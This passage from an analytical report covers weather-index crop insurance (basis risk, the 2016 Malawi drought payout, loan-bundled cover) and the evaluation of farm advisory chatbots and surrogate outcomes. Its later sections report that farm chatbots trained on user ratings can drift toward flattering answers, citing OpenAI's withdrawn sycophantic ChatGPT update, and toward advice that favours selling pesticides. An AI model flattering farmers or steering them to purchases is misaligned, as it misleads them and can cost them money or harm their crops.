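With a 25 percent loading, the family should buy very little of the 60 percent index. The payout that minimises squared error lowers the family's certainty equivalent from 174.1 to 172.7. Penalising underpayment lowers it further, to 170.8, even though this seems to favour the farmer. The penalty increases payouts only in years when the index triggers, while the higher premium leaves the family even worse off in years when it has a loss but receives no payout.

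Maier and Scherer also treat the trigger as given. Asymmetric penalties may still be useful for choosing a better trigger or a better measurement, which could reduce the number of unpaid losses, but the designer would also need to account for the premium.

Expected utility includes everything in the table of outcomes, but the answers depend on which utility function someone chooses. Lopez and Nkameni also warn that the resulting policy can pay out more on average than farmers lose, which some insurance laws may not allow. They propose a hybrid that uses the index where it is reliable and ordinary loss assessment where basis risk is too high. Their worked example is cyber insurance. On small farms, the cost of each inspection would limit how often an insurer could assess losses this way.

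### A minimum quality standard

A farmer cannot detect basis risk by reading the policy. In *A Minimum Quality Standard to Ensure Index Insurance Contracts Do No Harm* (2018), Carter and Chiu compare insurance with improved seed, whose quality is also hidden from the buyer. Seed has to meet national standards for germination and yield, but Carter and Chiu found no equivalent standards for index insurance in developing economies.

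The proposed test compares a household's expected utility with the contract, including its price, to its expected utility without insurance. A contract fails if it lowers expected utility. In the example, the 90 percent index passes and the 60 percent index fails. A cheaper contract could pass with a less accurate index, so a limit on basis risk alone would not be enough.

Carter and Chiu count the whole premium even if a government or donor pays it, because the money could help farmers in other ways. They also compare the insurance with a cash transfer of the same cost. Suppose a donor pays the family's premium of 20. Free cover from the 90 percent index raises the family's certainty equivalent to 194.8, whereas 20 in cash every year raises it to 194.9. The contract meets the minimum standard, but the donor has no reason to prefer it to cash.

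The test requires data on household income or consumption as well as past yields and index values. According to the AMA Innovation Lab's *What Should be the Minimum Quality Standard for an Agricultural Insurance Product?*, practitioners often worried that these data would be too difficult to collect. The lab, where Carter and Chiu worked, replies that a survey of about 600 households in Nepal cost only about $15,000. The standard is now the first of 14 indicators in a tool for assessing what insurance is worth to clients.

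Vidal, Budiyanti and colleagues describe a simpler set of checks in *An Assessment Method to Evaluate Index Insurance Quality and Effectiveness*, which a Columbia University student team prepared with the International Finance Corporation in 2025. One check is the expected loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer expects to return as payouts. The ratio alone cannot distinguish the two policies in the example, since both score 80 percent although one helps the family and the other harms it. Vidal and colleagues therefore also compare the timing of payouts with farmers' own bad years.

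A policy that passes the test on average may not benefit every farmer. A family whose fields lie over a ridge from the weather station may face much more basis risk than its neighbours while paying the same premium. If the survey covers enough locations, the test can also show where the insurer should not sell the policy.

### Who keeps the gain from a better index

The minimum standard also does little to limit profit, since a contract that leaves the farmer no better off than before still meets it. In the example, the family would pay at most about 17.3 for the 60 percent index and 20.6 for the 90 percent index, and each pays out an average of 16 a year. An insurer without competitors could improve the index, raise the price to 20.6, and keep the entire benefit of the improvement. If it left the price at 17.3, the family's certainty equivalent would rise to 177.4.

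Boonen, Li and Quan (2025) modelled this situation in *Monopoly Pricing of Weather Index Insurance* using 84 years of soybean yields from 45 Iowa counties. A single insurer sets a pricing rule to maximise profit. The farmer then chooses a payout formula to minimise risk after premiums and payouts. The risk measure gives equal weight to the average loss and the average loss in the worst fifth of cases.

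One neural network for turning monthly weather into payouts treated the weather data as a single long list. Another, a convolutional network, kept the data arranged by month and type of measurement, and produced payouts with less basis risk. The convolutional network raised the insurer's profit from 1.61 to 2.26 price units per acre, an increase of 40 percent.

The farmer also gained. The risk measure fell from 42.4 to 40.5, and the loading the insurer chose fell from 41 to 32 percent. The farmer's gain and the insurer's are measured in the same units, and the farmer received about three-quarters of the total.

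That result held when the insurer could choose only a single percentage loading. When Boonen and colleagues also let the insurer charge extra for cover against rarer, larger losses, its profit rose to 4.25. They cite earlier theory in which a monopolist that knows the buyer's preferences can take the whole benefit of insurance, and they argue that premium regulation matters in markets with few insurers.

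The amounts are weak evidence about smallholders, who seldom choose their payout formula. But the comparison shows why a public programme should not aim for accuracy alone. A government that pays for better satellite data should also check what happens to premiums, or invite insurers to compete to use the data.

### The 2016 drought in Malawi

Governments also buy index insurance. African Risk Capacity (2016), an African Union agency with an affiliated insurance company, sold Malawi drought cover for the 2015/16 season. Its model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a reference crop got enough water. It then combines the result with data on people's vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought affected and how much it would cost to help them.

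*The wrong model for resilience*, a critical report for the charity ActionAid (Reeves, 2017), gives the terms of the drought insurance for which Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. The policy would pay if the model estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people, with a response cost above $58.58 million. The payout would be a share of the cost above that threshold, up to $30 million.

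Malawi declared a national emergency in April 2016. In May, the government and aid agencies estimated that 6.5 million people needed food. The insurance model's estimate was 20,594, so no payout was due.

African Risk Capacity first checked the model as Malawi had set it up. The satellite rainfall agreed with measurements on the ground, and the model had performed as expected given its inputs. The agency and Malawian researchers then surveyed households and found that many farmers had switched to maize that matures in 90 days, while the model was set up for varieties that take 120 to 140 days. The timing of the season's rain had been particularly bad for the faster-maturing maize.

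With the crop assumption corrected, the model represented the drought reasonably well. The insurer amended the policy and announced a payout of about $8.1 million in November. According to Reeves, the money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the emergency began. The payout exceeded the premium but covered only about 2 percent of the estimated $395 million cost of the response. Malawi did not renew its policy for the following season.

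The number of people needing help was a sensible thing to estimate, so the error was mainly in the prediction rather than the objective. Neither a close fit to old droughts nor accurate rainfall data could have revealed it, because the farmers had changed what they grew. Finding that out required asking them, and a yearly survey of crop varieties would have been cheap compared with a policy worth up to $30 million.

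The amendment also has drawbacks as a precedent. An insurer that reopens its model after a disaster reintroduces the kind of loss assessment that index insurance was meant to avoid, and a country with less public pressure behind its claim might not get a review. A contract could instead state in advance how large a gap between the model's estimate and an official food assessment would trigger a review.

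African Risk Capacity also asked for an outside review, and Bavandi (2017) carried it out for the World Bank in *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness*. The review changed the model's inputs, including those for maize in Malawi, one at a time and then in combination, and measured how far estimated losses moved. The choice of water index alone caused major variation. This kind of test measures how stable the results are (precision) but not accuracy, since a model can produce very stable loss estimates for a maize variety that few people plant.

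Reeves describes an earlier four-year drought insurance scheme in Malawi that never paid out. Its index used a national average, so good rain in one region offset drought in another. If half the country gets 200 mm and the other half 600 mm, the average is an adequate 400 mm. Malawi did receive $11.2 million from later cover after the 2024 drought, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024).

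### Insurance tied to a loan

Insuring farmers can also protect their lenders. In Senegal, a rainfall policy for peanut growers has come bundled with loans from a microfinance lender since 2017. IPAR, a Senegalese research group, lists the policy's aims as compensating farmers for lost harvests, securing the lender's loans and encouraging investment. These aims can conflict, because a payout that clears a farmer's debt protects the lender before the farmer.

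One version, tested in Kenya, is called risk-contingent credit. IFPRI explains that the farmer pays no premium up front and that, if the index triggers a payout, the insurance offsets what she owes on the loan. She therefore does not need cash for the premium at planting.

Basis risk is more dangerous when the farmer is in debt. Suppose a family owes 80 for inputs and 20 for insurance, and a failed crop leaves it with 100. If the index triggers, the insurer repays the 80 and the family keeps 80. If it does not, the family pays the full 100 and has nothing left. Carter and Chiu single out as especially serious the case where a farmer borrows because of insurance that then fails to pay.

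Bundling insurance with loans can widen access to credit. In a trial in northern Ghana, *Insured Loans and Credit Access* compared ordinary loans with two insured versions, one that paid the farmer after a drought and one that paid the lender to clear the farmer's debt. Insurance raised the chance of receiving credit by 15 to 21 percentage points. The increase came from lenders approving more applications, as insurance did not make farmers more likely to apply.

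Farmers may value bundling insurance with a loan less than lenders do. In Malawi between 2005 and 2007, groundnut growers had to buy insurance to get a bank loan for inputs. Reeves reports that the insurance paid out for 9 of 1,707 farmers, and all the money went directly to the bank. In related research, farmers were much less willing to take an insured loan for hybrid seed than the same loan without insurance, even when the premium was fair.

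Control over the payout may be part of the reason. Innovations for Poverty Action found that farmers would pay 29 percent less for insurance if payouts went to a spouse's mobile-money account instead of their own, and 54 percent less if they went to a savings group. The study did not test payouts to a lender. These figures also do not show which account is best for the household, since a spouse might spend the money on food that the insured farmer would not have bought.

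Two recent evaluations examine how bundling affects farmers. Syll, Mbaye and colleagues (2025), in *Building weather-index-based insurance with agricultural loans*, studied the Senegalese product from 2018 to 2022. They looked at insurance uptake, farm investment, access to credit, resilience to climate shocks and well-being. 3ie, which funds impact evaluations, describes the design as quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers did not assign the insurance by lottery.

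The Kenyan evaluation supports stronger inferences. *Impact of risk-contingent credit and traditional credit on smallholders' agricultural investment* (Ndegwa, Shee and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 1,053 smallholders that compared insured loans with ordinary ones over several years. Without that comparison, a rise in fertiliser use could have come from the credit alone rather than the insurance. The same team's full evaluation, *Uptake and evaluation of innovative insurance-embedded credit for promoting resilience and livelihoods* (Shee, Ndegwa and colleagues, 2025), covers livelihoods as well as investment.

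A 3ie brief (2025) based on the Kenyan evaluation suggests that lenders could use insurance to offer cheaper and safer loans. It also recommends sending farmers regular updates on the index as simple pictures, so that they can anticipate a payout or prepare to go without one.

Who benefits depends on whether loans become cheaper. If crops fail one year in five and borrowers default each time, a lender must charge 25 percent interest to break even, ignoring other costs. If insurance clears the debt in 90 percent of the years when the crop fails, the break-even rate falls to about 2 percent. A borrower who pays the premium and still owes 25 percent interest is paying for the same risk twice. This arrangement would look like a success in an evaluation that recorded only repayment and the number of insured loans.

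### What insured households do with their land

Insurance can change how a household farms even in years when it pays nothing. Trials have typically found that insured households invest more and move towards crops with higher but riskier returns, which is usually one of the aims of the insurance.

Extra fertiliser could improve or degrade the soil, depending largely on whether the family leaves the stalks in the field. Insuring a single crop also makes that crop less risky than its alternatives, so a family might replace drought-tolerant sorghum with insured maize.

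Reeves argues that insured loans in Malawi reinforced a system in which smallholders borrow every year to grow tobacco and other input-heavy cash crops. The concern is reasonable, but the report does not compare soil or crop choice on insured and uninsured farms. An evidence review for UNDP (2026) found that farm insurance had positive effects in some settings and no effect or negative effects in others. It also found very few studies of cost-effectiveness. An average across such different products would not show how a particular policy affects the land.

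Insurance for herders could similarly reduce or increase grazing. Livestock insurance in Kenya and Ethiopia pays when satellites show unusually poor pasture. Suppose a family wants at least 10 animals left after a drought that kills 40 percent of its herd. Without insurance, it must start with 17. If a payout would replace the dead animals, the family can start with 10, which reduces grazing. But insurance also makes each animal a safer investment, so the family might keep more.

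In *To What Extent Does Catastrophic Drought Insurance Promote Climate Resilience?*, Jensen, Morsink and Schenkel (2026) registered a study of whether this insurance draws households away from other ways of coping with drought. The study uses data on 1,619 herding households. Earlier researchers had randomly distributed discount coupons among them, so the study does not have to rely on comparing buyers with non-buyers.

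The planned outcomes include the mix of animals, income sources, herd movement, spending on veterinary care and sales forced by drought. More varied herds or incomes would suggest that insurance supports other forms of protection, and less varied ones that it replaces them. None of these outcomes measures the pasture itself, but the satellite record that triggers the payouts could help show whether vegetation recovers more slowly after a drought where more herders are insured.

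## Using engagement and answer ratings to steer farm chatbots

A farm chatbot's objective is whatever its developers track while they improve it, such as the number of questions users ask or the ratings they leave. This is because a chatbot has no formula like an insurance index's, which anyone with the rainfall records can use to check what the index should pay.

### How developers build and steer a farm chatbot

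The Gates Foundation funded the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), which supported five teams that built chatbots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. All five used roughly the sequence described earlier for the bean grower in Embu. In one step, called retrieval-augmented generation, the language model draws on a library of vetted documents. Most teams' libraries held dozens to more than 100 sources, often manuals from research institutes and governments. Retrieval lets staff trace an answer to a document, but the system can still fetch the wrong passage, and the model can add information that isn't in the passage.

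Speech and translation software adds errors of its own. Collis and colleagues describe software that turned a Hindi question about mushrooms into one about mosquitoes, and translation models that confused one spelling of the word for paddy with the word for money.

FarmerChat was one of the five pilots. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version that let users give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a star rating with comments. Staff read the conversation logs, and the ratings helped them decide which content to improve first. Developers also steer a chatbot when they choose documents, replace the language model or decide which of two versions to keep.

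A team steering a farm chatbot needs some measure of success. Usage figures are very easy to collect because the software logs them, and ratings are nearly as easy. Expert scores take up agronomists' time, and farm outcomes require a survey after the harvest. A team that releases a new version every few weeks will therefore tend to rely on usage and ratings.

### What FarmerChat and the AIEP pilots reported

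The table sorts the main early results by what they measure.

| Reported result | Service | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 225,500 questions from 8,805 users in Kenya | FarmerChat | Use |
| About 75% of questions answered | FarmerChat | Coverage |
| About 80% of answers highly faithful to the retrieved text | FarmerChat | Answer quality |
| 67% of answers highly relevant | FarmerChat | Answer quality |
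| 16 of 20 users satisfied in a phone survey | FarmerChat | Satisfaction |
| 5 of the same 20 mentioned benefits such as better yields or pest control | FarmerChat | Farm outcomes, self-reported |
| Net promoter score of about 60 | AIEP pilots | Satisfaction |

Only one row covers what happened on farms, and it rests on five people's accounts. The number of questions is also hard to interpret because FarmerChat's users included extension agents and lead farmers, who often ask on behalf of others, and because 35 percent of users asked nearly 80 percent of the questions.

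Interface changes can also raise the number of questions. In February 2024 the FarmerChat team added follow-up questions that users could tap, because many people struggled to phrase their own. At peak times these made up more than 45 percent of interactions. At that share, the log contains about 182 questions for every 100 that users came up with themselves. The suggestions may well have helped farmers, but a team judged by the number of questions would keep them even if they hadn't. Usage can also fall because the advice worked, since a farmer whose cow has recovered has no reason to ask again.

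Faithfulness, one of the quality scores, compares an answer with the passages the system retrieved, so an answer copied from an outdated manual would pass. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues drew their interviewees from active users, which for one round of focus groups meant those who asked at least two questions a week. The interviews would rarely have included farmers who had given up on the service.

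For the AIEP pilots, the survey firm 60 Decibels asked more than 800 users how likely they were to recommend the service, on a scale from 0 to 10. The net promoter score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. The pilots averaged 60, well above the firm's benchmarks for digital farm services of 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar, so users clearly liked the service. However, 30 percent of respondents had some higher education, and a third of farmers did not find the information easy to understand. Farmers can also recommend a service even if they cannot afford to follow its advice.

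Funders can also make use an objective. Collis and colleagues suggest making continued grants for the shared software behind such services depend on measured adoption. That is better than paying for software nobody uses, but a team could meet the condition without helping farmers.

### Does personal advice beat generic advice?

Chatbot developers usually assume that advice fitted to one farmer's field is better than the same advice for everyone. Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer (2024), in *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories*, tested this with agronomists instead of AI. Their trial covered three seasons in 2022 and 2023 in 257 villages, 100 in the Indian state of Haryana and 157 in Kenya.

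In half the villages, chosen by lottery, agronomists examined smartphone pictures of farmers' crops and sent each farmer advice every 14 days. In India, farmers took the pictures themselves, while in Kenya a trained "champion farmer" in each village did. In the other villages, farmers received a standard message every 14 days, timed to their sowing date. Because both groups received messages, the trial measured the effect of personalising advice but not the effect of giving advice at all.

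Personalisation had no detectable effect on farmers' knowledge, their use of recommended practices, crop damage or yields. The estimated yield was 2.3 percent lower in the personalised villages, with a margin of error from a 6.5 percent loss to a 1.8 percent gain. Farmers did not notice whether their messages were personalised. In the generic villages, 44 percent believed the messages were tailored to their crop's needs, almost the same share as in the personalised villages.

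Part of the reason is that much of the personalised advice was not very specific to the farmer. In India, about two-thirds of the personalised messages on wheat contained no advice, usually telling the farmer only that the crop looked well, and about 1 percent addressed a specific problem in the pictures. The Indian half was a weak test, both because of these messages and because only 10 percent of invited farmers enrolled in the first season and 27 percent in the last.

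In Kenya, roughly 70 to 80 percent of invited farmers enrolled for maize, and more than half of the personalised maize messages dealt with a specific problem. Yields still showed no gain, although the margin of error runs from a 19 percent loss to a 12 percent gain. Farmers also rated the personalised advice as less helpful than the generic advice.

There was one effect, on labour. In the personalised villages, families used about 4.6 fewer hours of hired labour per season, and women in the family worked 1.5 hours more than the average of 1.8 hours in the generic villages. Ceballos and colleagues suggest that families who regularly went to photograph the crop did other jobs while they were there. The cause is uncertain, because the change did not clearly grow with the number of messages. If they are right, an app that counted each picture as engagement would be counting some unpaid family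 work as success.

The result shows that developers cannot assume personalisation adds value. It does not show that chatbots are useless, because these messages arrived on a fixed schedule, whereas a chatbot answers the questions farmers choose to ask, when they want to ask them.

### Did reading the messages help?

Ceballos and colleagues next asked whether the advice had failed because farmers were not reading it. Farmers had not been assigned to read or ignore the messages, so the researchers used matching. They estimated each farmer's propensity score, the probability that someone with the same recorded characteristics would report reading at least a quarter of the messages. They then compared each reader with three non-readers who had similar scores, grew the same crop and lived in the same type of village.

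Readers had a higher opinion of the advice than non-readers, knew slightly more and used slightly more of the recommended technologies. These differences were similar for generic and personalised messages. Readers scored about 0.13 points higher on the knowledge test than non-readers, who averaged 4.1. The matched results cover opinions, knowledge and adoption, but not yields or income.

Matching removes differences in recorded characteristics such as age, schooling and land, but it removes differences in keenness only to the extent that those characteristics predict it. Keenness alone could produce the whole measured gap of 0.13 points. Suppose half of farmers are keen, 80 percent of keen farmers and 20 percent of the others read the messages, and keen farmers score 0.22 points higher because they seek out information everywhere. Readers would then outscore non-readers by 0.13 points even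 if reading had no effect. Causation may also run the other way, because farmers who find a message useful are more likely to read the next one. Both reading and adoption are also self-reported, so farmers who like to give the welcome answer will report more of both.

A different measure of engagement from the same trial points in the opposite direction. Indian farmers who had received more messages reported more crop damage and somewhat lower yields. The messages probably did not harm their crops. Farmers with problems may have been more willing to enrol, and those who photographed their fields may have noticed more damage.

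Ceballos and colleagues conclude that investment should aim to increase engagement instead of focusing only on personalisation. Their evidence supports part of this conclusion. A message that nobody reads cannot help, and only about 60 percent of farmers who reported receiving messages said they had understood them. Voice messages and plainer language are therefore worth testing. But getting farmers to open more messages may not improve their farms. Daily reminders, for example, would probably raise the reading rate without making the advice any better or easier to understand.

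Researchers could randomly assign farmers to receive voice or text messages, then compare their reading, harvests and incomes. Until such a study links reading to harvests and incomes, reading is an unproven surrogate outcome.

### Scoring answers one fact at a time

Developers who distrust usage figures can have experts judge the answers. The AIEP teams did so in the scoring exercise described earlier, using a "golden" set of 114 questions and reference answers written by agronomists. Every language model scored highly, and the differences were not statistically significant. A team can use such a test to reject a bad model, but it helps little in choosing between good ones.

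Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, describe a finer test from Digital Green, the non-profit behind FarmerChat. Experts corrected answers to 11,966 questions about farming in Bihar, and the team split the corrected answers into 110,723 "golden facts". One example sets the first dose of urea for rice at 60 kg per hectare, three weeks after transplanting. For any new answer, the test computes two shares:

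recall = golden facts that the answer contains / all golden facts for that question

precision = facts in the answer that match golden facts / all facts in the answer

Recall measures completeness and precision measures correctness. F1 combines them and is high only when both are high. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini by training it further on the golden facts. Newer models have since overtaken this small OpenAI model. The table shows how the change affected results on different tests.

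| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of golden facts | 26.2% | 50.3% |
| Precision against golden facts | 64.3% | 53.3% |
| F1 | 37.2% | 51.8% |
| Relevance to the question | 94.4% | 87.5% |
| FActScore, which checks facts against Wikipedia | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RAGAS, which checks answers against retrieved text | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Share of 308 comparisons in which agronomists preferred it | 34.1% | 65.9% |

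A team relying on FActScore or RAGAS would have kept the old version, while one relying on F1 or agronomists would have switched to the fine-tuned model. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues argue, plausibly, that Wikipedia lacks the specialised knowledge needed to check such answers. They also acknowledge that the fine-tuned model may make more claims that general sources cannot verify.

They accept the lower precision because they consider leaving out a dose or a safety warning worse than adding a slightly inaccurate recommendation. But for a question with ten golden facts, at the average rates in the table, the old model would give about 2.6 of them and 1.5 other claims, while the new model would give 5.0 of them and 4.4 other claims. Many of the extra claims may be true but absent from the experts' list. A few may be wrong doses, and precision counts a wrong dose no more heavily than a harmless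 extra claim.

For this reason, the team also checked the answers to 200 pesticide questions for contradictions of the golden facts. The baseline produced about six contradictions, and the fine-tuned system produced about three when a second model rewrote its facts in a friendlier and safer form. These numbers are too small to establish an improvement.

The test also depends on which questions the experts reviewed. They gave priority to the 20 percent of question types that make up 70 percent of the volume, as well as to unusual questions and those the model was unsure about. This was sensible with four reviewers, but it lets past use influence whose problems get a verified answer. The fine-tuned model did best on irrigation, with an average F1 of 61 percent, and worst on when to harvest, with 45 percent. The right harvest date depends on the variety, the weather and the market, so a fixed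 list of facts cannot capture it well.

### Chemical errors, refusals and questions back

Pesticide advice needs stricter tests, because a wrong dose can ruin a crop or injure the person spraying. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) presents a set of Bengali farming questions built from 284 official publications. For questions about treatments, its test compares the chemicals, doses and units in an answer with those in the source.

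Without the source passage, the best of six models gave a correct treatment 44 percent of the time. With exactly the right passage, the best model reached 54 percent, and each of the six still made unsupported chemical claims in 4 to 7 percent of answers. Correctness required an exact match, so the accuracy figures probably understate how many answers were usable. However, the test supplied the right passage, which a working chatbot would have to find.

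A low error rate can be misleading if the model avoids answering, and a developer who ranks models by errors alone could choose one that tells farmers very little. Without the source, the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B made unsupported chemical claims in only 1.7 percent of answers, but it gave a correct treatment in just 12 percent. Similarly, a model in Digital Green's results had 94 percent precision but supplied only 13 percent of the golden facts.

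Sometimes, though, a chatbot should withhold an answer. Reza and colleagues included unsafe requests that a model should refuse, and vague ones where it should ask for the most useful missing detail. Fine-tuning on correct answers made their model less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Their analysis of this was exploratory, but the result makes sense, since a model trained only on examples that contain answers is never shown when to withhold one.

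User ratings could discourage a chatbot from asking the questions it needs to give safe advice. In one of FarmerChat's phone surveys, users asked for guaranteed responses. A farmer who asks for a dose and gets a question about her crop's growth stage may well give a thumbs-down, even if asking was the safest response.

The fine-tuned Bengali model also did much worse on 350 questions from real farmers, which tend to be short and leave out details. Its word overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.31 on the constructed general questions to 0.12, and 41 percent of its answers contained unsupported claims, the highest rate of the six models. The rise in unsupported claims is more worrying than the fall in word overlap, because word overlap penalises short answers even when they are correct.

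Another approach is to have a person review the model's advice before it reaches the farmer. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Ghana that checks draft pest advice against a database of registered pesticides and then sends it to an extension officer for approval. On 1,240 simulated cases, 94 percent of the full system's answers met every policy rule, compared with 62 percent for the language model alone. Another language model scored the answers. In an earlier comparison with officers' decisions on 135 reports, that scoring model had flagged 16 of the 19 answers that needed a real correction.

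Officers accepted the other 116 reports, or 86 percent, without substantive changes. This is good evidence that the advice looked right to trained people. However, the officers reviewed the reports during training sessions, and nobody tracked the results of the advice through to a harvest.

### What a correct answer can leave out

Officers corrected 19 draft reports, 16 of which needed changes to the choice or dose of pesticide. They often added the brand names sold locally or the amount to mix in a knapsack sprayer. A farmer cannot buy an active ingredient without knowing the name it is sold under. FarmerChat's users had similarly asked for answers to include whether the recommended inputs were available.

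To save time, the Ghanaian system also reused officer-approved advice in 60 percent of the simulated cases. The crop, pest and growth stage had to match, and the system also took account of location and the description of the damage. The matching rule does not include money or labour, so a family with no cash could receive advice that an officer had approved for a family with plenty.

Collis and colleagues also found it hard to write golden questions that were not trivial and still had a single correct answer, because the answer depends on what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already applied, and which inputs she can find and afford.

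In a hypothetical case, caterpillars threaten 80 kg of a family's maize, worth $20. A spray costs $18 and would save three-quarters of the threatened maize. Picking the caterpillars off by hand would save half and take two days of family work, valued at $1.80 a day using the 60 percent rate from Kenya.

| Advice | Maize saved | Value of maize saved | Cost, including family labour | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
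| Spray | 60 kg | $15.00 | $18.00 | −$3.00 |
| Pick by hand | 40 kg | $10.00 | $3.60 | $6.40 |
| Do nothing | 0 kg | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An answer recommending the spray could name the right product, dose and safety precautions and pass every test in this section, yet leave the family $3 worse off. The best advice would change if the family had no time to spare or the infestation threatened five times as much maize, even though the facts about the spray would stay the same.

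### Pressure to please and to sell

Some answer scores may favor advice to spray over advice to wait. Digital Green's specificity measure checks for seven kinds of detail, including instructions such as "apply" or "spray", the names of chemicals or other inputs, and measurable doses. The usefulness score used in Ghana counts details such as dosage, dilution and safety instructions. These details help when a farmer needs a pesticide. But advice to wait three days and look again has no dose or dilution, so it will look incomplete unless the scorer makes an exception.

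Other parts of these projects work against such a bias. Digital Green's reviewers keep both answers when organic and chemical methods are legitimate alternatives, and a third of the treatment questions in *KrishokChat* involve no chemical. A developer could measure any remaining bias by taking questions where agronomists consider a free remedy just as good as a purchased one, and comparing how often the chatbot recommends a purchase before and after tuning.

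Training a chatbot on user ratings can encourage flattery, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and said that training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A farmer who asks whether the pesticide she has just bought suits her crop might similarly prefer to hear yes. The risk was smaller in the early FarmerChat, because staff mainly used ratings to improve the content. Digital Green has since explored training on the preferences of agronomists. They have less reason to reward flattery because the questions are not about their own farms, but they may still favour long, detailed answers.

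Sales are a stronger incentive. DeHaat, a partner in one of the AIEP pilots, also sells seed, fertiliser and pesticide to farmers, and IFFCO Kisan, a partner in another, belongs to a fertiliser cooperative. These commercial ties do not show that either chatbot gives biased advice. If a company deliberately used a chatbot to sell more pesticide, the problem would be a conflict of interest, as with the dealer's app described earlier.

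A seller of farm supplies could misspecify its chatbot's objective even if it wants to help farmers. Suppose it judges the chatbot by how often farmers act on the advice, but its only record of their actions is what they buy in its shop. It would then count a farmer who buys a recommended spray as having followed the advice, but not one who spends two days picking off caterpillars by hand as the chatbot suggested. Each update based on this measure would favour answers that lead to a purchase, even if nobody at the company had asked for that.

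Collis and colleagues report that several AIEP partners are preparing rigorous evaluations of how the chatbots affect yields and livelihoods. These evaluations will also need to record what families spent and how long they worked, since a trial that measured only the harvest would favour the spray over picking by hand.

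## Testing whether a measured target tracks household welfare

Developers who optimize a service for a proxy target, such as yield or the number of farmers who adopt a practice, need evidence that the target reliably tracks household welfare.

### The test, and why correlation cannot replace it

Researchers first define the final outcome and when to measure it, for instance household consumption over the next three years, including the lean months before harvest. They then randomly choose villages to receive the service, and measure both the proxy target and the final outcome in all the villages. Comparing villages with and without the service gives its effect on each measure. After several trials, researchers can check whether the services that raised the proxy most also raised the final outcome most. If so, developers have grounds for judging the next version by the proxy alone.

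One trial can show that a proxy is poor, but not that it is good. The two West Bengal lending schemes had equal repayment but different effects on farm profit, so repayment alone was a poor guide there. If their effects on profit had also been equal, that might have been a coincidence.

A cheaper check is whether farmers with high values of the proxy are better off. This can mislead, as in a hypothetical case with two kinds of farmer who sell or eat maize worth $0.20 a kilogram.

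| | Better-off farmer | Poorer farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3,000 kg | 1,500 kg |
| Value of maize | $600 | $300 |
| Other income | $400 | $240 |
| Spending on inputs | $100 | $40 |
| Consumption | $900 | $500 |

Across these farmers, each extra kilogram of maize is associated with about 27 cents more consumption. A new service raises everyone's yield by 200 kg, so a developer relying on that pattern would predict a $53 gain in consumption. But farmers spend an extra $60 on inputs to get maize worth $40, so their consumption falls by $20. Of the $73 error, $60 is input spending, which yield does not measure. The other $13 arises because farmers with high yields also have more outside income, which makes yield look more valuable than it is.

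### Surrogate outcomes and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because waiting to see who survives can take years. They use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement such as tumour size, to predict a treatment's effect on the later outcome that matters. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates in 1989:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

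W is the treatment, Y the final outcome, S the surrogate and X what researchers knew about each person beforehand. The formula means that once S and X are known, W gives no further information about Y. Yield fails this criterion in the example, because a poorer farmer who uses the service and harvests 1,700 kg consumes $480, while a neighbour without it who harvests the same amount thanks to well-timed rain consumes $540.

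Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the worst case the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The maize service does this because it raises yields, and more maize is good for a family, yet the service leaves the family worse off. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists formal conditions that rule the paradox out. The condition that fails here requires farmers with the service to do at least as well, at any given yield, as farmers without it.

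Doctors hoped that suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs after a heart attack would prevent deaths. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a well-known trial of these drugs, called CAST, enrolled 1,498 patients and ended early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die as those on a placebo.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions, suggested by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, for spotting the danger in advance. The first is whether the treatment might harm the outcome by another route, which on a farm could be input costs, debt or extra work. The second is whether something else might explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together, as wealth does in the example. The third is whether the treatment might change the surrogate for some people when the outcome depends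 on it mainly for others. For instance, advice could raise yields mainly on large irrigated farms, when an extra bag of maize matters most to families without irrigation.

A proxy that works on average can still fail some families. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes research on what share of people might be harmed even when the proxy looks favourable for them.

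### Combining early measurements into an index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to use several early measurements at once. Their method needs two sets of data. The first is a trial that records who received the treatment and the early measurements. The second covers other people and records the same early measurements along with the final outcome. From the second set, researchers estimate the surrogate index, which is the expected outcome for someone with given early measurements:

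μ(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

They then calculate the index for everyone in the trial. The difference between the average index in the treated and comparison groups is the predicted long-run effect.

The prediction is correct under three assumptions. First, assignment in the trial must be as good as random. Second, the early measurements must meet Prentice's criterion, which means they capture every way the treatment affects the outcome. Third, the two groups of people must be comparable, which means the same early measurements imply the same expected outcome in both.

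In the maize example, an index based only on yield wrongly predicts a gain of $53. If the records also covered input spending and other income, and these varied enough between farmers to separate their effects, the index would value each kilogram of maize at $0.20 and each dollar of spending at −$1. It would then correctly predict a loss of $20 (0.20 × 200 − 60 = −20).

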